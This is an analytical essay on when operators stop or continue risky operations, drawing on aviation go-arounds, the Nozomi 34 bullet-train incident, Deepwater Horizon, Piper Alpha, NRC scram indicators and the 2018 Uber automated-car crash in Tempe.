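A go-around uses extra fuel and time, and it can go wrong. Close to the ground, the crew must add power, raise the nose, retract the flaps and wheels in the right order, and follow a new route, often while a controller is talking to them. Blajev and Curtis report that one in ten go-around reports describes a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits or running low on fuel. Crews may be less likely to write a report when nothing goes wrong, so the share among all go-arounds could be lower. In the flight data, crews exceeded the maximum speed for extended flaps in 2.4% of go-arounds in single-aisle jets and 3.4% in twin-aisle jets.

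Part of the danger comes from lack of practice. A short-haul pilot may go around once or twice a year, and a long-haul pilot once every two or three years. Blajev and Curtis reviewed 64 go-arounds that official investigators examined between 2000 and 2012. In 80% of the fatal or plane-destroying accidents for which both pilots' experience was known, at least one pilot was short of relevant experience. Crews delayed the decision in 39% of the high-risk cases but in only 8% of the moderate-risk ones. Hesitation may therefore make the go-around itself more dangerous, although the incidents were hand-picked and some crews may have delayed because the situation was already confusing.

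If every crew obeyed the rule, about 4% of approaches would end in a go-around. If one in ten of those had a potentially hazardous outcome, there would be 40 such outcomes per 10,000 approaches, which is more than the 29 go-arounds of any kind that crews made per 10,000 in the flight data. Crews would probably handle go-arounds better with more practice, but nobody knows by how much.

Under the stopping threshold, if at most one unstable landing in 29,000 ends in an accident, going around every time is worthwhile only if the average accident costs at least 29,000 times as much as a go-around. A fatal crash could easily cost that much, but only about one accident in seven was fatal on IATA's averages for 2021 to 2025.

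Pilots are not necessarily right to land 97% of the time, because the average combines slightly fast approaches to long, dry runways with very fast approaches to short, icy ones, where going around is clearly worthwhile. A rule that treats both alike requires many needless go-arounds, and pilots may learn to ignore it even when it matters.

### Fewer rules and more talking

Blajev and Curtis therefore proposed changing the rule as well as enforcing it. Crews would still check the approach at 1,000 and 500 feet, but could continue if they could correct any problem by 300 feet.

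Researchers from the US Federal Aviation Administration and NASA tested this idea in flight simulators. In their first two experiments, they made airline crews land from various unstable approaches, without letting them go around, to measure how well the crews could recover. In a further experiment, pilots tried the simplified criteria. Campbell, Zaal and colleagues found little difference in touchdown quality when pilots decided whether to go around at 300 feet instead of 500, but the differences became significant at 100 feet. The crews flew by hand on a wet runway in moderate turbulence, which should make the result conservative, but they had no passengers or schedule to worry about.

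Deciding later gives crews more time to correct a harmless error, and should mean that a larger share of go-arounds are needed. It also leaves crews less height to carry one out. The simulator results concern landings, so they don't show whether pilots would follow the new rule more often.

The other remedies concern what the two pilots say to each other. In the Presage survey, 56% of pilots who recalled a go-around said someone had prompted the crew to make one, compared with 13% of those who recalled landing. Fewer than half of those who landed had discussed going around. The prompts may have caused some of the go-arounds, but pilots would also speak up more when an approach looked worse.

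At many airlines, the pilot who isn't flying speaks only if something is wrong. Silence can mean that all is well, that the pilot has missed the problem, or that a junior first officer doesn't want to challenge the captain. Blajev and Curtis recommend that this pilot announce at set points on every landing whether the approach is stable. If it isn't, the pilot should repeat "unstable" every 100 feet and finally call "go-around". The first officer then only has to state a fact, which is easier than questioning a captain's judgement. The calls should continue until touchdown, because in about half of runway excursions on landing, the approach was stable until the landing.

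They also want the deciding pilot to answer "continue" instead of "landing", because "landing" suggests that the matter is closed, while "continue" leaves the choice open.

Automatic warnings could help with this, and Blajev and Curtis think they might be the most effective remedy. They also recommend a no-fault policy for go-arounds, targets for compliance, and a follow-up without punishment after each unstable landing. The Foundation wanted airlines to try the new criteria before it formally adopted them. None of its evidence comes from an airline that measured compliance before and after introducing these measures.

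### Nozomi 34

On December 11, 2017, the bullet train Nozomi 34 left Hakata, in southern Japan, for Tokyo at 13:33. JR West ran it as far as Shin-Osaka, where the Central Japan Railway Company (JR Central) took over. The train ended its run at Nagoya, which it reached at 16:53 with about 1,000 passengers on board. Nobody was hurt, but that night staff found a crack in the frame of a bogie, the assembly that carries the wheels. The crack ran 146 mm up the side of a steel beam 170 mm high, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2019).

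Before the first stop, a cabin attendant had heard a high-pitched whistle in car 13. Over the next hour and a half, staff in several cars noticed a burning smell that came and went. The conductor reported it by radio and later reported that it had gone. Then passengers in car 13 complained of smoke. The conductor told a dispatcher in a calm voice about "something" like smoke, and the dispatcher did not think it was an emergency.

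A JR West supervisor in the control centre suggested an inspection, and three maintenance workers boarded at Okayama at about 15:15. From then on, experts on board could hear the noise, and dispatchers could order the train to stop by radio.

Company rules favoured stopping. The dispatchers' manual called for the safest action when the situation was unclear, and the crew's flow chart for strange noises began with stopping the train. But JR West told investigators that the flow chart did not apply because the crew hadn't thought the noise was dangerous. The dispatchers had a separate chart of noises that called for a stop, with imitations such as "Go-Go-Go" and "Ka-Kon-Ka-Kon", but the noise on Nozomi 34 was more of a "ting".

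### "No problem in the train running"

At about 15:31, one of the maintenance workers told a dispatcher that the smell was faint but the noise was severe. He said he would like to look under the floor and asked whether there was time. The dispatcher asked whether anything hindered the train's operation. The worker said he didn't think it was that bad, but he couldn't tell without looking underneath.

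The dispatcher heard this as a no. He asked again, and the worker now proposed inspecting the train at Shin-Osaka "to secure safety". The dispatcher missed the proposal because he had taken the receiver away from his ear to answer a colleague. The colleague was asking about the state of the train and was ready to stop it between stations if there was a problem. When the dispatcher came back on the line, he asked the worker to wait a moment. A second maintenance worker, who had been listening, concluded that the control centre was arranging the inspection.

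The maintenance workers then suggested switching off the motors in car 13 to see whether the noise changed. They meant this as a fallback if they couldn't inspect the train, but the dispatcher thought they had chosen it instead of an inspection. At about 15:38 another dispatcher asked if they could assume there was "no problem in the train running". A worker answered that he couldn't judge without checking under the floor.

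Switching off the motors made no difference. Shortly before Shin-Osaka, a dispatcher told the worker he had already asked many times, but wanted to confirm that the worker thought nothing was hindering the train. The worker said again that he couldn't tell, but that the train was certainly not in its usual state.

The Japan Transport Safety Board criticised these questions because they were based on the assumption that the train would continue. It thought they probably made the maintenance workers reluctant to give a more alarming report. It was less sure whether the questions also kept the conversation from moving on to stopping the train, which it called only "somewhat likely".

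The wording of the questions also mattered, regardless of anyone's feelings. If a dispatcher asks whether there is a problem, the train keeps running when the answer is "I can't tell", but that answer would be a reason to stop if the dispatcher had asked whether the train was safe. The maintenance workers said several times that they couldn't tell. By the time JR West's dispatcher briefed JR Central, this had become a report that nothing hindered the train.

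### Each waits for the other

The dispatchers assumed that the maintenance workers, as the experts on the vehicle, would tell them plainly if the train was dangerous or needed an inspection. The maintenance workers thought the decision belonged to the dispatchers, who already knew the workers wanted to look underneath it. The Board concluded that each side had probably relied on the other to call for a stop.

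This resembles the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone hopes somebody else will bear the burden of acting, except that the people on Nozomi 34 don't seem to have been avoiding a burden. Each side had a sensible reason to think the decision was the other's. The dispatchers, who had the authority, could not hear the noise, and the maintenance workers who could hear it did not think the decision was theirs. Adding these experts may even have made a stop less likely, because the dispatchers could feel reassured when the experts did not clearly demand one.

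The three workers got off at Shin-Osaka, the end of JR West's territory. As the train pulled away at 16:03, they heard a scraping sound from car 13 and reported it. The JR West dispatcher did not think the report was urgent. The JR Central dispatcher who received it next thought the sound was the ordinary creaking of a train standing at a platform.

The two companies' dispatchers, who worked in the same place, could also have held a joint consultation. JR West's dispatchers had taken part in 361 of these since April, usually because a train was late or likely to be. Nozomi 34 was on time, so they didn't hold one until the train had stopped at Nagoya. A rule that calls for consultation when there is a delay doesn't cover a fault that hasn't caused one yet.

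JR Central had meanwhile sent its own maintenance workers to Nagoya. They heard a rattle as the train came in, and a technician at their depot asked the control centre to hold it for an inspection. The doors had already closed, but a dispatcher who overheard the request told the driver not to move. The workers then found oil leaking under the floor. One clear request had been enough to stop the train, but the comparison isn't entirely fair to JR West's workers, because the team at Nagoya had heard a louder noise than the earlier team heard from the platform at Okayama.

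The Board suggested that two familiar biases may have contributed: seeing an abnormal situation as normal, and favouring information that fits one's hopes. Either explanation is hard to test in a single case. The confusion over who was arranging the inspection is better documented and explains much of what happened.

### Noise reports at two railways

JR West received 101 reports of strange noises on its line between April 1 and December 11, 2017. Maintenance staff boarded the train to inspect it in four of those cases, or 4%. JR Central had 156 reports on its line in the same period, and its staff boarded in 127 cases, or 81%.

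The Board warned that a simple comparison might be improper because the circumstances of each report differed. JR West's reports included creaking doors, rattling under the floor and buzzing from the ceiling. JR Central may have had more serious noises, or stations where it was easier to get staff on board. But the Board concluded that JR West habitually waited until a train reached its terminus. Both companies eventually inspected every train that had produced a report.

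JR Central's 127 inspections also involved boarding trains in service rather than stopping them, so they aren't evidence that its staff were more willing to stop a train than JR West's. In the 101 cases at JR West, a crew stopped a train for an inspection once, and the dispatchers never did. So a JR West dispatcher had many examples of noises that could wait but almost no recent example of one that justified a stop.

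JR West's crews could stop a train when the signs were dramatic enough. In January 2017, a conductor on another Nozomi saw sparks and heard clanging as the train entered a tunnel, and the driver made an emergency stop. In 2010, smoke and a burning smell on a third train came from a damaged gearbox that was leaking oil. The Board thought JR West could have used such cases to teach staff what a serious fault sounds and smells like.

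### What JR West changed

JR West now wanted dispatchers to ask maintenance workers, "Will you inspect the vehicle?" instead of asking whether anything hindered the train's operation. The worker has to make a decision to answer the new question, so "I can't tell" is no longer an adequate reply.

From January 2018, the company put people with maintenance experience in the control centre. It also introduced an app for group calls between crews and dispatchers, and began training dispatchers and maintenance staff together. It wrote a rule for combinations of noise, smell, haze and vibration, so that staff no longer had to match a single noise to a list. Crews practised recognising the smell of hot oil and the sound of a faulty train.

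Managers repeatedly told staff to put the judgement of people at the scene first and not to hesitate to stop a train if they couldn't confirm that it was safe. JR West also stationed more maintenance teams along the line and decided to install sensors to detect abnormal bogies. The sensors could help a good deal by giving dispatchers evidence that doesn't depend on how someone describes a noise, but they could also produce false warnings.

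It is unclear whether any of this led to more stops. The Board's report, published in March 2019, lists the changes but gives no count of stops or inspections after them. Even if stops increased, the company made so many changes at once that it would be hard to tell which one was responsible.

### Fear of punishment

Neither case shows that fear of punishment was what made people carry on. The researchers who surveyed pilots didn't vary the penalties for going around, and few of the pilots expected any. Peer pressure had slightly more influence on pilots who landed than on those who went around, so some may have worried about looking incompetent in front of a colleague. But the pilots who landed still rated peer pressure well below their own experience as a reason for landing.

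The Board does not list fear of punishment among the reasons why JR West staff kept Nozomi 34 running. The supervisor in the control centre had told the dispatchers to stop the train and inspect it if anything was abnormal, which makes it less likely that they expected trouble for doing so. Fear may still have played a part, given how the company had treated the driver in the Amagasaki crash twelve years earlier. The Board relied on statements from staff who still worked for the company, and they may not have volunteered that they were afraid of delaying a bullet train.

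## How does production pressure appear in accident reports?

After a disaster, investigators can read the budgets, emails and performance reviews, so they often describe production pressure in great detail. They find it much harder to establish whether the pressure changed anyone's decision.

### An expensive well

On April 20, 2010, gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven workers died, and the rig sank two days later. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig and employed the drilling crew, and Halliburton pumped the cement that had to seal the bottom of the well.

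BP had planned to spend $96 million on Macondo but had spent more than $142 million, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011). The well was at least 38 days behind schedule, and renting the rig cost about $533,000 a day. Macondo ranked in the bottom tenth of comparable wells on both speed and cost. EHS Today's *Deepwater Horizon* gives a larger overrun, $58.34 million. That figure is close to the extra spending BP's partners had authorised, so it may include money not yet spent.

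Every day at BP's Macondo well, staff on the rig compared how long each task took with the fastest time on record. BP's senior drilling staff could earn annual bonuses of more than $100,000, which depended partly on evaluations that tracked speed and cost. A supervisor had praised John Guide, who led BP's wells team, for championing a culture in which every dollar counts. The evaluations also covered safety, but mostly through injuries and safety meetings, which are poor indicators of the risk of a blowout. BP's register of risks at Macondo listed how each one could affect the schedule and budget, but not safety.

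One decision concerned centralizers, which hold a steel pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement can surround it evenly. BP used fewer than the number indicated by Halliburton's computer model. Guide had argued in an email that extra ones might get stuck and would take ten hours to install. Ten hours cost about $222,000 at the rig's daily rate. Guide later told investigators that a delay would also have carried risks, which is plausible. But the chief counsel's team found that nobody had systematically compared those risks with the risks of using fewer centralizers.

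### A failed test and a wrong explanation

On the day of the explosion, the crew was preparing to seal the well and leave it. Heavy drilling fluid had been holding back the oil and gas. Before replacing much of that fluid with lighter seawater, the crew needed to know that the cement would hold, so they ran a negative pressure test, in which they lowered the pressure in the well and watched for signs of a leak.

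The crew could not get rid of the pressure in the drill pipe, which reached about 1,400 pounds per square inch. A Transocean supervisor attributed it to a "bladder effect", saying that heavy fluid above a rubber seal was pressing on it and raising the pressure underneath. BP's two representatives on the rig, known as well site leaders, accepted the explanation, and the test was recorded as a success. Everyone who later testified or spoke to the chief counsel's team about the bladder effect agreed that it does not exist. The National Academies traced the accident to the decision to proceed after repeated tests had indicated that the cement was not an effective barrier.

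The well site leaders could easily have asked for a second opinion. Two senior BP managers, both engineers, were visiting the rig that day, and others could be reached by phone. But BP had no rule requiring them to call. One of its executives told the commission that escalating a doubtful result was "sort of the behavior that we expect from people". BP has apparently since made such calls compulsory.

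The chief counsel's team blamed this mistake on poor training, the lack of clear criteria for passing the test, and the well site leaders' deference to an experienced crew. These causes can explain the mistake without financial pressure. Further tests would have taken time, and people on a well that is behind schedule may be more inclined to accept a reassuring theory, but nobody has shown that this happened here. If the well site leaders believed the theory, they saw no problem that required stopping, much like the pilots who thought they could handle an unstable approach.

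### Authority on paper

BP told workers in its code of conduct to stop if they had safety concerns, and promised not to tolerate retaliation against anyone who did so in good faith. Transocean and Halliburton also had stop-work programmes. The crew still carried on, even though they had, on paper, the kind of no-blame rule that safety experts often recommend.

A joint panel of the US Coast Guard and BOEMRE, then the federal offshore drilling regulator, listed the crew's failure to stop work after multiple hazards and warnings as a contributing cause, according to gCaptain's *CSB Animation Details Deepwater Horizon Blowout*. But the panel also found no evidence that crew members were aware of the multiple anomalies of the last two days, according to EHS Today. These findings most likely fit together because different people saw different warnings and nobody combined them. For example, BP's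 engineers on shore knew that the cement job was unusually risky, but they did not stress this to the people who ran the test or watched the well afterwards.

The chief counsel's team thought that making everyone accountable works well for personal safety but can leave nobody responsible for the safety of the process as a whole. Any worker can see that a colleague is about to get hurt and shout "stop", but a leak at the bottom of a well goes unnoticed unless somebody looks for it and can interpret the readings. After the blowout, one BP engineer told the company's investigators that he had no idea who was accountable for compliance with its drilling safety standards.

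### The alarm that let the crew sleep

Gas detectors on the Deepwater Horizon could set off a general alarm throughout the rig. Mike Williams, Transocean's chief electronics technician, testified that managers had "inhibited" the alarm because they did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning, as Claims Journal (2010) reported. It had been inhibited for a year, according to PBS.

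By Williams's account, which the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) repeats, an inhibited detector still reported gas to a control panel but sounded no alarm. gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* defends inhibiting detectors in places such as welding shops, or cabins where steam from a shower may set off a smoke sensor. Transocean responded to Williams by releasing statements from crew members who had heard alarms, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

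The joint investigation faulted the officers on the bridge because they received 20 alarms for the highest level of gas and did not tell the engine room to begin an emergency shutdown. The inhibited alarm therefore can't explain their inaction, though it may have left other crew members less time to escape.

The stated purpose of inhibiting the alarm was to protect people's sleep, so this is not a clear case of production pressure. It was a crude answer to alarm fatigue, because inhibiting an alarm silences true warnings along with false ones.

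### Did cost cause the blowout?

In June 2010, the House Energy and Commerce Committee told BP's chief executive that the company had repeatedly chosen risky procedures to save money and time. That November, Fred Bartlit, the presidential commission's chief counsel, seemed to contradict this when he said the commission had found no case in which anyone who knew the risks and the costs had chosen to give up safety for money. "We studied the hell out of this," he added, according to the Associated Press (2010). A lawyer suing BP called the finding absurd.

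Bartlit soon qualified the statement. According to ProPublica, he complained that the media had drawn overly broad conclusions and said that "money enters in" on an operation costing $1.5 million a day. Senator Bob Graham, one of the commission's chairmen, had meanwhile spoken of a "compulsion" to finish the well. In his final report, Bartlit called it reasonable to infer that the overruns had affected decisions, consciously or not.

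BOEMRE's *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011) listed BP's "cost or time saving decisions without considering contingencies and mitigation" as a contributing cause.

Bartlit's first statement and BOEMRE's finding can both be true, because Bartlit was describing what people consciously intended, while BOEMRE was describing money-saving decisions that nobody had properly checked. The House committee's claim about BP's purpose is much harder to reconcile with Bartlit's statement. BOEMRE also had some reason to emphasise BP's failings, because under its earlier name, the Minerals Management Service, it had approved BP's plan to set a cement plug unusually deep in the well.

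Almost all the staff who spoke to investigators said that cost and time had not put them under extra pressure. Some may have been protecting themselves or their employers, and people can also stop noticing a pressure that is always there. The chief counsel's inference relies heavily on a table of nine decisions that increased risk. BP or its contractors had a safer alternative in every case, and seven of the nine choices saved time. But the table only lists examples of decisions that raised risk while potentially saving time. To show whether BP tended to put saving time ahead of reducing risk, it would also need to include the occasions when BP spent time to make the work safer.

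EHS Today quotes a remark that may be better evidence of how managers thought. In an exchange about installing a sleeve in a well, Guide responded, "We will never know if your million dollar flush run was needed." He was right, and a manager with a budget can easily question a precaution when nobody will know whether it was needed.

### Piper Alpha

At about 10 p.m. on July 6, 1988, an explosion on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform run by Occidental in the North Sea, started a fire that killed 167 people. Pipelines connected Piper Alpha to other platforms, including Occidental's Claymore and Texaco's Tartan. Both kept producing after the first explosion, even though this could feed the fire.

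The operators of each platform controlled their own production and could shut it down, according to BTW Media. Piper's manager had no direct control over the other platforms. The people trying to escape the fire on Piper had the most urgent reason to want those platforms shut down, but they depended on someone else to order it.

A common explanation in popular accounts is that Claymore and Tartan kept pumping because a shutdown would have been expensive and their managers were waiting for approval from shore. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that the managers were ill prepared for an emergency on a platform connected to their own. The two explanations are compatible. A manager with no plan for a fire on a connected platform has to work out on the spot whether stopping would help, while the cost of stopping is already obvious. But the lack of preparation would be enough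 to explain a delay even if production had been worth nothing.

A prompt shutdown might not have saved Piper, because the pipelines already held large amounts of gas that would have stayed there after production stopped. Tartan's gas line burst at about 10:20 p.m. and at first released about three tonnes of gas a second, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin. Tartan's manager therefore had around 20 minutes after the first explosion to stop production before the line burst. Claymore's line burst an hour after Tartan's.

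Cullen also criticised Occidental's fire protection. The company kept the platform's diesel fire pumps on manual during diving operations, which no other operator did, and ignored a recommendation to stop, according to the Oil & Gas Journal (1990). As with the inhibited alarm on the Deepwater Horizon, people had disabled an automatic protection to avoid an everyday problem, presumably the danger to divers near the pumps' intakes. But automatic pumps might not have helped much, because scale would have blocked many of the sprinkler heads.

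Production pressure can affect the regulator as well as the company. Perhaps the most important of the inquiry's 106 recommendations was to move responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also oversaw production, to the Health and Safety Executive, according to Energy Voice. The government accepted Cullen's conclusions at once (Hansard, 1991). The presidential commission later found a similar conflict in the United States, where the Minerals Management Service had a financial incentive to promote the drilling it was supposed to make safe.

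### A target that counts shutdowns

At BP, a stop showed up as lost time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts the stops themselves. A scram is a rapid shutdown of a nuclear reactor, which either an automatic system or an operator can trigger. Since 2000, the NRC has used the number of unplanned scrams as one sign of how well a plant is run. It looks at the previous four quarters and calculates:

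unplanned scrams × 7,000 / hours of operation

Only hours when the reactor is critical (sustaining a nuclear chain reaction) count as operation. A reactor that runs 80% of the time is critical for about 7,000 hours a year, so the result is roughly the number of scrams in a normal year.

According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), a plant is green up to a value of 3, white above 3, yellow above 6, and red above 25. The NRC set the first limit so that about 95% of plants would be green. It used risk models to set the other two at the values where the yearly probability of reactor core damage would rise by about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000.

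| Critical hours in the past four quarters | Two scrams | Three scrams | Four scrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.8 (green) | 2.6 (green) | 3.5 (white) |
| 7,000 | 2.0 (green) | 3.0 (green) | 4.0 (white) |
| 6,000 | 2.3 (green) | 3.5 (white) | 4.7 (white) |

A fourth scram in a year always turns a plant white, because a year doesn't have enough hours to keep the value at 3. A third does so only if the reactor has been critical for fewer than 7,000 hours. This happened to the Callaway plant in Missouri, which had three unplanned scrams in 2020 and ran for fewer hours than normal. The NRC moved it to a category with additional inspections, according to GlobalSpec.

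The formula counts every unplanned scram equally, whether an operator shut down the reactor because of a dangerous fault or because they misread a gauge. According to the NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000), some people in the industry warned that counting manual scrams could send operators and managers the wrong message and discourage a necessary shutdown. Published counts of how often people take over from automated cars raise a similar concern.

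The incentive to wait is limited because a scram by the automatic system counts too. Waiting helps the plant's score only if the operator fixes the problem without any scram. Most plants are also far from the limit. There were 92 scrams in 2000, fewer than one per reactor, and a first or second scram rarely changes a plant's colour. The pressure should be greatest at a plant that has already had three, and such a plant may well have more faults that call for a shutdown.

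There are reasons to count manual scrams. Even a needless scram disturbs the plant and can put demands on its safety systems and staff. If the NRC left manual scrams out, a plant could also improve its score by having operators shut the reactor down just before the automatic system would have.

### What the NRC's trial could measure

The NRC and the industry tested a replacement measure that counted any unplanned shutdown, manual or automatic, completed within 15 minutes of starting, whatever the method. A manual scram would normally meet that definition, so it is hard to see why the new measure would have made operators feel freer to order one. A slower shutdown would not have counted, which might even have rewarded operators for taking their time.

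Thirteen plants tested the replacement indicator for six months from October 2000, and it counted the same eight scrams as the original. The NRC then checked all 92 scrams from 2000 and found that the replacement would probably have missed 13. A simple clarification would have captured six of those, but nobody could find a simple way to include the other seven. The NRC (2002) kept the original indicator and acknowledged that the replacement had not resolved the concern that operators might hesitate to scram a reactor.

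The six-month trial compared two ways of counting, but it could not have shown whether the indicator made operators hesitate. The NRC continued to judge the participating plants by the old indicator throughout the trial, so operators had the same incentives as before.

The indicator still counts manual scrams. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, reports about half as many scrams per year since 2020 as in the first five years of the programme, and treats this as a sign of better performance. Scrams would also fall if operators had become reluctant to shut reactors down. However, King also reports that the yearly number of events that could have led to serious accidents dropped by about 60% over 25 years. We might expect that number to rise if operators had kept reactors running despite real faults, so the drop makes it less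 likely that reluctance explains much of the fall in scrams. The comparison isn't perfect, because some of those events begin with a scram. Separate figures for manual and automatic scrams would be more useful, since reluctance should mainly reduce the manual ones.

In April 2026, the industry asked the NRC to drop a second indicator, which covers scrams with complications. Riti (2026) argues in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* that it is redundant because the main indicator already counts every unplanned scram. The NRC acknowledged the request (Benney, 2026, *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting*). Dropping the second indicator would leave the original concern about manual scrams as it stood in 2002.

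### What accident reports leave out

Accident investigators rarely count the late, expensive projects on which somebody stopped work anyway, or on which nobody stopped and nothing went wrong. Without that count, we can't tell whether delay makes accidents more likely. Suppose half of all blowouts happen on wells that are behind schedule. Delay would look dangerous if only one well in ten were behind schedule, but irrelevant if half of all wells were.

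Macondo was among the slowest tenth of comparable wells, but hardly any wells that slow blow out. Delay can also be a symptom of danger instead of a cause, since a difficult well can be both late and dangerous even if nobody working on it is in a hurry. At Macondo, oil or gas pushed into the well in March, and the crew had to bring it under control. Later, drilling fluid leaked into the surrounding rock, and engineers responded by planning a delicate cement job with an unusually small volume of cement.

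Hindsight tends to make accidents seem more foreseeable than they were. PBS reports that the lawyer Richard Nagareda, speaking to the Wall Street Journal about the Deepwater Horizon, described the idea that "if something bad had happened, it must have been preventable".

The bladder effect is a good example of how hard it is to correct for hindsight. Less than a week after the explosion, one of the well site leaders explained this theory in an email. BP's vice president of drilling, who had been on the rig during the test, replied with several lines of question marks. The chief counsel's team concluded that if he had heard the theory on April 20, events would probably have turned out differently. That may be right, since the theory makes no physical sense. But when he replied, he knew that the well had blown out, whereas on the rig he would have heard the theory from an experienced crew who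 thought nothing was wrong.

Comparing an accident with normal practice can help show whether production pressure was unusual. BP saved time by sending home the technicians who could have checked the cement with a special measuring tool. That looks reckless in retrospect, but according to the commission's findings, as quoted by ProPublica, most operators would have skipped such a check at that stage and relied on the pressure test. The decision may still have been bad, but it is poor evidence that BP was under more pressure than its competitors.

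Near misses can provide another comparison. In December 2009, a Transocean crew in the North Sea ran a negative pressure test, judged it a success, and began replacing the heavy fluid with seawater. The barrier then failed and gas entered the pipe to the rig, but the crew closed the well in time. Transocean lost 11.2 days of work and more than £5 million. A crew can therefore trust a test too much and still avoid a disaster. Two wells are too few to tell whether schedule pressure made the difference, and the chief counsel's team did not compare the pressure on the two crews.

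The survey of airline pilots comes closer to having a proper comparison group, because it included both pilots who stopped and pilots who carried on and landed. Commercial pressure influenced those who landed only slightly more than those who stopped, a much smaller difference than a reader of the Macondo emails might expect. However, an ordinary flight may be under less pressure than a well that is more than a month behind schedule.

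Drilling companies could study this better with records they already keep. The logs from BP's rig included how long every task took and why work had stopped. Researchers could compare wells that were behind schedule with similarly difficult wells that were on schedule, and count how often each crew repeated a test with doubtful results, called shore or closed the well.

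## What happened when automated cars were tuned to stop less often?

People on the Deepwater Horizon had to decide on the spot what a doubtful reading meant, but engineers make part of that decision in advance for an automated car when they choose how certain the software must be before it brakes hard. In March 2018, a test car from Uber, the ride-hailing company, killed a pedestrian. Uber's engineers had made its test cars wait one second before emergency braking because they were worried about false alarms.

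### Six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at a spot with no crosswalk. Uber's experimental driving system was driving a Volvo SUV towards her at about 44 mph. The operator, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

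| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | First detection; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle or unknown, changing several times | Standing still or travelling along the next lane |
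| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; one-second suppression of braking begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alarm sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |
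| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The car first detected Herzberg early enough to stop, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the software relabelled her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as a new, stationary object while she walked steadily towards the car's lane. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

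By the time the software recognised the danger, only hard braking could help. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the software waited one second before acting, which Uber called "action suppression". The pause gave the software time to check the hazard or find another path, and gave the operator time to take over. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* says the car alerted the operator as the pause began, but the NTSB found that it gave no alert until the pause ended.

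After the pause, the software braked hard only if it could still prevent the collision within Uber's limits. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

### What the pause cost

When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car needed more than a second to reach full braking. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that, under that limit, a car that braked immediately instead of pausing would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph, instead of 39. By the same calculation, if full braking had come on at once, the car would have hit her at less than 20 mph, or she might have had time to walk clear.

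So removing the pause would have helped, but Uber also needed to let the car brake abruptly. A much longer delay came before the pause, when the software took 4.4 seconds after first detecting Herzberg to determine that she was in the car's path.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking would probably have done better than Uber's software. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected the emergency. The simulated car missed her in 17 cases and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and it stood to benefit from a good result. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested a real car of the same model with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly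 before hitting it.

### The missing safeguards

Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. According to both companies, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Uber and Volvo solved both problems after the crash.

The operator was the remaining safeguard. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin a response that could prevent the crash. But a television show was streaming on the operator's phone, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone.

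The NTSB linked this to automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully when it rarely fails. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times. The operator's complacency would reflect reliance on a system that gives few alarms rather than alarm fatigue. But complacency doesn't fully explain her behaviour, because she had placed the phone in the centre console before the drive began. Uber could dismiss operators for using a phone at the wheel.

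Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two operators. Uber's second person might have noticed a colleague watching television, even though watching the road was not their main job. A lone operator also had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

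Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible offence. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Because the checks were selective, the 18 cases are weak evidence of how common the problem was. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

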